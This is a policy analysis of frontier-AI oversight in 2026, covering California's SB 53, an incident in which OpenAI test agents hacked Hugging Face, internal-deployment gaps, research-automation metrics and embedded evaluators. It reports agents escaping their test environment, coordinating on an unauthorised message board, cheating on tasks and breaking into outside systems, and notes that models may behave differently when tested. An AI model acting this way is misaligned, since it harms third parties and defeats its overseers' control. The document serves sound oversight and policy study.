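SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

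Three invented events show how the definition works.

If a developer loses control of an agent and it disables hospital equipment, injuring a patient, the incident meets the third part of the definition, and the developer must tell OES within 15 days. If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If a nurse had injured the patient by following a chatbot's bad advice, the developer would probably not have to report it, because nobody lost control of the model.

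Suppose an agent gets into the control system of a water plant, and an engineer disconnects it before it changes anything. The first three parts of the definition would not cover this near miss, even though the agent might have poisoned thousands of people, because they require actual harm. The developer would have to report the event only if the agent had deceived the developer and the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

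In one hypothetical case, an agent being tested for hacking ability escapes its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies files. Repairs cost $2 million, or 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold, and nobody is hurt. The first part of the definition doesn't cover this, because it concerns the weights of a frontier model rather than a victim's files. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. The exemption for evaluations may not apply, since the test was meant to elicit hacking rather than deception of the developer, but exploiting a software flaw isn't necessarily deceptive. The developer is the first to judge whether the incident must be reported, and if it decides not to report, OES has no report to review.

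The 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, and Mondaq lists "discovers" among the terms the law leaves undefined. Discovery could mean the moment an automated monitor raises an alert, or the moment a manager concludes that the alert was serious. A developer with poor monitoring may also discover an incident much later than a careful one would, which delays its duty to report.

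The whistleblower part of SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads only to property damage. The definition that determines when a developer must file a report omits this, so a developer would probably not have to report a theft of weights that caused $50 million of property damage but no injury.

### What the first year produced

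The state's reporting system was not ready when the law took effect. At the end of January 2026, OES offered only contact details, Mondaq reported. It now has a confidential online portal for developers and the public, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The page doesn't give the number of reports OES has received or name any company that has filed one. Starting in January 2027, OES must produce a yearly summary of incidents, but it won't cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many developers send them.

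The frameworks and release reports are easier to observe because developers post them on their websites, but not all of them add new information. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also meet the transparency report requirement by including the required facts in a system card, which many developers already issue with a new model. For these companies, the main change in 2026 was that they could be fined for false statements and broken commitments.

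Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend wider incident reporting that would include loss-of-control events such as the summer's hackings. The order suggests that officials doubted the existing definition covered the attack on Hugging Face. Newsom also signed two laws on independent auditors that month. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for audits and a state registry of auditors. Despite that headline, neither law requires companies to use the auditors, as Jefferson Public Radio points out.

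On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits illegal business practices, so Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to support his case.

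The choice of law affects the size of the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he has said there were 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, though courts can count violations in other ways. Bonta also wants an order requiring better monitoring and secure test environments, which may matter more to OpenAI than the money.

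In the lawsuit, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would continue to share information with Bonta's office. No court has decided who is right. But if the 15-day reports had given the state a full list of incidents, Bonta would have had less need to demand one by subpoena.

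### The changes proposed in November 2026

The agencies' recommendations, published as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would close several of these gaps. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would:

- cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and make developers report more kinds of incident
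- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees
- require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development
- license auditors and make independent testing mandatory

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. The auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. None of this is binding until the legislature acts.

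Auditors depend on developers for work and access. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies. The panel therefore suggested that the state might assign auditors itself.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that both laws, like California's, are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

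When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. If a developer determined on 1 March 2027 that an incident met both states' definitions, it would have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. Hochul's office also announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. A permanent office that assesses developers could notice a missing or implausible report, but SB 53 gives OES no such role.

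The Illinois audits address a different weakness, which is that an official who reads a framework can judge whether the company's promises are adequate but not whether the company keeps them. An auditor could compare the framework with test results, staff records and logs. How much the state and the public learn will depend on the auditors' access to these records and on how much of their findings they share. Until 2028, New York and California will have to rely mainly on what companies tell them.

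### The argument over "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's disclosure approach as a response to uncertainty. Rules written too early may entrench the wrong precautions, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law produces evidence in the meantime and lets companies, which hold most of the expertise, choose and adjust their own precautions. According to the report, the results will depend on which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency.

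The American Enterprise Institute likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the law leaves room for experimentation and lets later rules respond to demonstrated risks.

Critics object that the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the law's weaknesses partly to technology industry lobbying.

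The law's text and its first year support ARI on this point. SB 53 gives OES no power to inspect a company or demand its logs, and the most detailed dispute so far is about answers to subpoenas. The argument that disclosure will produce evidence for later rules also depends on a definition of incidents that covers events before they become disasters. SB 53's definition excludes most near misses, so a year without reports could still have included dangerous events in which nobody was hurt.

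The Carnegie report doesn't claim that SB 53 is enough. It says California must improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has joined OES and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, so both now have a stake in the outcome. This gives them relevant experience but makes the report a less independent assessment of the state or the industry.

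The opposite objection is that each state will write its own rules. Michigan and Massachusetts have also considered bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears overregulation will slow development. La Nación reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws.

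So far, the state laws seem to duplicate work more than they impose contradictory duties. A developer could probably write one framework for all three states and use the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. The states' different definitions of an incident are a bigger problem, because lawyers would have to assess the same event three times, perhaps within days. SB 53 partly anticipates a federal solution by allowing OES to let developers comply through a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict. The law also blocks new city and county rules on the same subject. In a signing statement quoted by Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

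### Who is outside all three laws

All three laws focus on developers. They don't require a compute provider to report that a customer has rented enough chips for a 10²⁶-operation training run, so states can't use the provider's bills to find developers that haven't reported themselves. Data suppliers and cloud companies that resell models have no reporting duties either, unless they are also frontier developers. Amazon, for example, doesn't have to tell California which of its customers use Claude.

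The laws also leave out deployers, who may be the first to see harm. A hospital that builds a scheduling tool on a frontier model could report an accident to OES as a member of the public, but it has no duty to, and OES may choose not to review the report. The hospital also might not know whether the model or its own software was at fault. The model's developer might be able to tell, but it has no duty to report until it learns of the accident.

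## The attack on Hugging Face and the use of AI inside developers

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. In July 2026, agents taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that the agents were its own. No customer was using the agents, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

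### Who knew what, and when

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The table shows what OpenAI and others knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew | What outsiders knew |
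|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left each other notes on an internal server and reached the internet | One team saw an agent doing this | Nothing |
| 27 June | Agents had taken control of the server | Staff traced an alert to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | The server had failed the night before | Staff found the takeover and shut the server down | The software's maker learned of the flaw on 6 July |
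| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Not yet aware | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | An AI agent system was responsible, but not whose |
| 19 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert started an investigation, with no link yet to Hugging Face | No change |
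| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | Its agents were probably responsible | Hugging Face learned this from OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI published a statement | – | The public learned of OpenAI's role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that an autonomous agent system had carried it out from start to finish. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company had not determined which model powered the agents. The attacker was still unidentified in press coverage on 20 July, such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

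Neither company's records were enough on their own to identify the source of the attack. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail in the story. Without it, the identification would probably have taken longer.

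OpenAI also had an internal information gap. The team that saw an agent using the message board in late May did not make the leaders who handled the 5 July incident aware of it. Those leaders fixed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

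### What the later reports added

The public learned the details gradually over another five weeks. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later, it said that the second model was a prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. It first described the message board publicly at a security conference on 5 August.

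The August reports also explained the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the marking system would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

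OpenAI learned this by reading the agents' written reasoning afterwards. The same review showed that unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The evidence was therefore in OpenAI's logs before the attack, but an overseer who asked in June for a list of known incidents would not have received it, because nobody at OpenAI had yet looked for the pattern.

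METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a separate analysis on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, but that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The sighting in May, the June alert, the response on 5 July and the investigation that began on 19 July all fall outside those dates. Outsiders therefore have an independent account of the attack itself, but depend on OpenAI to explain why it didn't stop the agents earlier.

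### What governments learned

California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but none of the 16 entries in its public timeline of the incident is a notice to a government, so the public can't tell from the timeline how quickly officials heard.

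IFP, a Washington think tank, agrees that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident and adds that New York's RAISE Act would not have either. Federal law imposes no general duty to disclose such incidents. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA lists some narrower duties. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI is not yet one. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks, but OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

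A second case involved longer delays. In June, OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after the discovery.

A reporting deadline could shorten only the second delay. California's and the EU's reporting rules would not have guaranteed that Australia was notified, because they direct reports to Californian and European officials.

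### Why internal use leaves few traces

When a developer releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. A model that stays inside the company has no customers and leaves no public trace. The Hugging Face attack became public because the agents left OpenAI's systems and broke into another company, which disclosed the attack.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four legal frameworks treat internal use: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It notes that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than released ones. A company may run a version that complies with any request, or let a model change code and start training runs.

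Kwon and Casper find that it is often unclear whether the rules apply to AI used inside developers. EU law covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a system that speeds up commercial model development would not qualify for the exemption, though this remains untested. The two state laws require large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but do not define the word. The federal bill would make developers hand over code, data and weights on request, but its main sanction is a ban on releasing the model, which would not deter a company that plans to use it only internally.

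The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. The model may be far more capable by March, but no new disclosure is due if the company judges each change immaterial. The EU's Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the developer largely decides what is material.

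Finally, regulators can ask a company for documents only if they know that the law covers it, and those documents may be the only proof that it does. New York's law partly solves this by requiring large developers to register every two years, but it does not require them to list their internal models. In the EU, a developer must provide a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

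Six months before the attack, Kwon and Casper warned that a regulator can learn of an accident from an incident report that leaves out the events that led to it. That warning describes the attack well. But they define internal deployment as use of a working system within the company, which excludes models still under development. OpenAI's agents were in training runs and tests, so a law that closed all three gaps for internal deployment under this definition could still have failed to cover them.

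They also discuss alternatives for lawmakers. One option is to apply the rules based on a system's function, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well, but officials would have trouble checking a company's description of that function. Another is to limit the total inference compute a model may use before it is assessed. Officials could check that more easily, but it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

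### Fourteen ways to measure AI's part in AI research

The internal use that most concerns overseers is AI research, because a model that does more of the work of building its successor could speed up progress while fewer people check the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Kwon also co-wrote this paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

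The table gives their ratings. Feasibility is how easily someone could collect the data, and sensitivity is how much a company might object to sharing it.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Comparison of human, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of planted sabotage that the company's checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
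| Tests for deception, sabotage and cheating | High | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and time saved | High | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
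| Incidents in which AI subverted research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute by purpose | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they aren't entirely consistent. Chan and colleagues call the metric on high-stakes decisions one of the "most feasible starting points" for companies that want to track oversight, but rate its feasibility only low to moderate.

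The easiest metrics to share mostly show what models can do in tests or how useful staff find them. The most revealing metrics are harder to get. For example, a breakdown of compute by purpose would show how a developer divides its FLOP between training, experiments, its own AI agents and customers. Developers probably track this closely already to control costs, but rivals could learn a lot from it about their resources and priorities. Epoch AI's estimates from public sources only split OpenAI's compute roughly in half, between research and products.

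For example, a developer might use 500,000 H100-equivalents to serve customers and 50,000 to run its own research agents in one year, then 750,000 and 225,000 the next. Customer use would have grown by half and internal use 4.5-fold, tripling the ratio of internal to customer use from 0.1 to 0.3. Growth in the business alone would not explain that increase. But if the developer's next model needed half as much compute for the same work, its agents could do twice as much without any change in the ratio.

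Compute's share of research spending is simpler to calculate. A company that spends $6 billion of an $8 billion research budget on compute has a share of 75%. The share rises if AI replaces staff, but also if chips become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together. They also warn that most of the metrics show automation only after it has happened, and that companies could understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention.

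Developers publish some of this by choice. Google's parent, Alphabet, says AI generates half of Google's new code, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put his company's figure at about 90% in 2025. The figures may not be comparable, because companies can count AI-generated code in different ways. Anthropic has also published a staff survey about whether a model could replace a junior researcher and, according to IFP, eight months of results on open-ended tasks from its technical staff. But in 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used in initial training. IFP finds that the law does not require developers to disclose the vast majority of useful information about automated AI research, so they release it selectively or not at all.

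### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September brief from GovAI recommends changes to incident reporting in the EU and the American states. One would require reports of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This seems the easiest to justify, since the Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation, and a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale.

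GovAI also wants developers to report near misses. If such a requirement had covered what OpenAI found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 20 July. Even the faster report might have described only a hijacked server, because the people in charge did not understand the message board. Officials would also have needed the staff and authority to act within three days.

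Officials could receive too many reports of near misses to review. OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees in its models consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. If a company ran 5 million tasks a month and one in 1,000 met a loose definition of a near miss, officials would receive 5,000 reports a month from that company alone. Lawmakers could instead require an immediate report when an agent gets past the limits of its test environment or enters another organisation's systems, and a monthly count of all other near misses.

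GovAI makes two recommendations about evidence. The first is to develop more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face. An identifier attached to an agent's internet traffic could work in ordinary use, but an agent that has escaped its controls might also lose or remove the identifier. Developers' logs would then matter more, and GovAI's second recommendation is that the rules specify which data developers must preserve. OpenAI saved the contents of the hijacked server on 5 July, although rebuilding the server wiped the message board, and another company might not have saved anything. Storing agents' logs costs money, and some internal logs contain trade secrets, but a company can keep them itself until an investigator needs them.

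In July, OpenAI chose both the investigators and the dates they examined. Independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses would improve on that arrangement, and would help most if a regulator set the scope. Investigators would see security flaws and details of unreleased models, so they would have to keep some findings confidential, at least until the company had fixed the flaws. The cost of investigations is a good reason to reserve them for serious cases.

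The brief also proposes a trial of safe harbours, which generally protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. This protection might persuade a developer to describe a failure before its lawyers know how serious it is, but it could also shield a negligent company. If a broad safe harbour had covered the July attack, California might have found it harder to sue OpenAI in November. A trial limited to near misses that harmed nobody outside the company would carry less risk.

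Finally, GovAI recommends that developers make plans to fix failures, that someone check whether they carry them out, and that other companies learn the lessons. OpenAI's experience in early July supports the checking in particular. It closed several security holes in two days. A written plan would have listed those repairs as complete, but the agents found another way out on the first day after testing resumed.

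### Regular reports on automated research

Overseers can't learn from incident reports how a developer normally uses AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for its lack of verification, wants developers to disclose this regularly. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 26 October that the group's framework would let the federal government see more of how AI is used to develop new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

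*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in August, proposes that large developers file confidential reports on AI research automation every quarter and after any material change. The government would publish combined figures in an annual report. Accredited private verifiers could also be ordered to examine a company if the government had cause.

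Quarterly reports suit slow trends better than emergencies. A report for April to June 2026 would have been due in July at the earliest, and it could not have included a message board that senior staff did not know about. The duty to report material changes would be faster, but the company probably decides first whether a change is material, a weakness that Kwon and Casper identified in other rules. Officials could correct a bad decision if they had some reason to order an examination.

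IFP instead wants developers to publish information on research automation voluntarily, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants officials to keep safety standards up to date, and confidential figures are enough for that. IFP also wants outside experts to study the trends, and an annual total would give them little data. But if publication is voluntary, each developer can omit whatever looks bad.

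IFP considers the secrecy objection manageable because leading American and Chinese developers probably already understand most of the general technical information. That argument is weaker for how much compute a company uses for each purpose, which its rivals don't know. Publishing only combined figures protects this information only partly when there are few companies. If three developers use 10%, 20% and 30% of their compute for internal agents, and the government publishes the average of 20%, the first developer can calculate that its two rivals average 25%. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's exact figure.

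The work involved in reporting depends on what the reports contain. Developers already keep accounts of compute and research spending, so a quarterly table of both would take little extra work. Reporting AI's role in every important decision would require new surveys and agreed definitions, and staff might understate how much they rely on it. Compute is also easier to check, at least in total, against compute providers' bills. Officials would need a developer's logs to check how it divided that total between customers and its own agents.

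## US government access to models before release

A government can also examine a model directly instead of relying on its developer's reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the US Commerce Department, has done this by agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the security agencies a much larger role.

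### What the order sets up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the cybersecurity agency CISA). It gave them 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, such as hacking. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological weapon would apparently not qualify.

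Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early. The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before release, but the public may wait longer because the order doesn't limit the time between the partner release and the public release. If the partners received a model on 31 March, everyone else might not get it until May.

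The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the order doesn't define "trusted partners". The firm also expects that developers of models with strong cyber capabilities will have to ask the government whether they are covered, because they can't see the benchmark.

The order names no statute as the legal basis for these reviews and says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits unless an existing or new statute allowed it. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials can't force companies to hand over models without invoking the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules.

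### What the White House kept secret

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order doesn't classify the framework. An official told Axios that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

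A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Semafor noted that any other company would have to decide whether to join without reading the terms. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders won't learn the evaluation criteria or the reasons for any decision.

The public also lost an existing source of information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

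### Two restricted releases

Two disputes in June, before the framework was ready, showed how the government might use its influence over releases.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Suspended on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch | Limited launch on 26 June instead of a general one |
| Who decided | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals; Anthropic then cut off every customer | OpenAI, at the government's request |
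| Who had access | No customers | A small group of partners |
| Duration | 19 days | About two weeks |
| Criteria never published | How serious a flaw justifies suspension, and what a company must do to end it | How to qualify as a partner, and what the model had to show before general release |

Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone to avoid compliance problems. Anthropic would have struggled to establish the nationality of every person behind a business account. The dispute concerned a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

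The legal basis for the letter looks weak. Export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export regulations a strained fit. A model's answers don't exist until it writes them, and BIS, the export control agency, has said that potential access to technology is not a release. The control category that would have covered model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had already abandoned.

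Accounts differ on who chose GPT-5.6's first users. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted them. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which leaves unclear whether officials could reject any of them. De Mooy wrote in early August that roughly 100 organisations had approved access under the government's informal process, which still had no published eligibility criteria.

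The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that Anthropic's treatment made later requests hard to refuse. The timing supports this, since OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after Lutnick's letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. His comments suggest OpenAI would not have chosen the delay itself, but they don't prove it feared an export order.

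### Three meanings of "access"

People who argue about access to frontier models may mean any of three things, one of which is permission to use a restricted model. According to *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), Anthropic initially gave its Mythos Preview model to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms. Those firms could use the model to find flaws in their own software, but this didn't entitle them to know how Anthropic had trained it.

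Another is what testers may inspect:

| What a tester receives | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the version for customers | What an ordinary user could get the model to do |
| A version without safeguards | What it could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Weights | How the model works internally, and how easily further training changes it |
| Logs from training and internal use | What earlier versions did, and how staff responded |

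A tester who sees only the outputs customers get might find that a model refuses every request to attack a server, and never learn that it could carry out the attack. The order promises the government "access to covered frontier models" without specifying which kind of access it means. RUSI sees a similar weakness in the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. RUSI adds that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access developers have given them.

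The third meaning is the right to see test results. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies.

The US government can therefore close its own information gap without closing anyone else's. If the NSA found, for example, that a model could break into a type of file server that hospitals use, it might tell the developer. A hospital that uses both the server and the model might receive a software patch through a clearinghouse that the order also creates, but nobody would have to tell the hospital what the model can do. The British government would depend on the US government or the developer for the result, and the public might not learn that the test had taken place.

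Allied governments don't know whether they can become trusted partners. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Merchant notes that Australian organisations gained access to Mythos Preview only in later rounds, and argues that Australia should negotiate formal commitments on access. She thinks the June suspension showed that the United States has the legal standing to restrict access by nationality. The Harvard essay gives reason to doubt that legal standing, but customers in Australia lost access regardless.

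Deployers in the United States had no more warning. De Mooy describes universities, health systems and banks as having an "uncertain dependency" on models that a government decision can switch off.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Even full access shortly before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this proposal because it hopes to do such work itself, but the attack supports its argument about timing.

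Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to embed such evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page. It commits the companies to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Its summary describes audit reports going to the board committee and does not mention the government or the public.

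The table shows progress by early December. The accord's dates come from a White House statement on a 3 December meeting with the companies, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Commitment | Progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as the first; gave METR employee-level access |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | Signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November |
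| Accord: internal team, external auditor and announced process for controls | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum standards for controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Accord: first review by board committee | Companies "will aim" for 31 January 2027 |

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a question about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators said that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. METR is a non-profit, but its team is small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six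 people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A team that size could still investigate a few specific claims well.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this narrower task, in which evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish their findings. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, an evaluator with access to logs could look for uses that the monitoring missed.

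OpenAI's agreements seem to fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but says they won't have employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention the September pledge. The agreements cover only a first phase, so OpenAI could still widen access.

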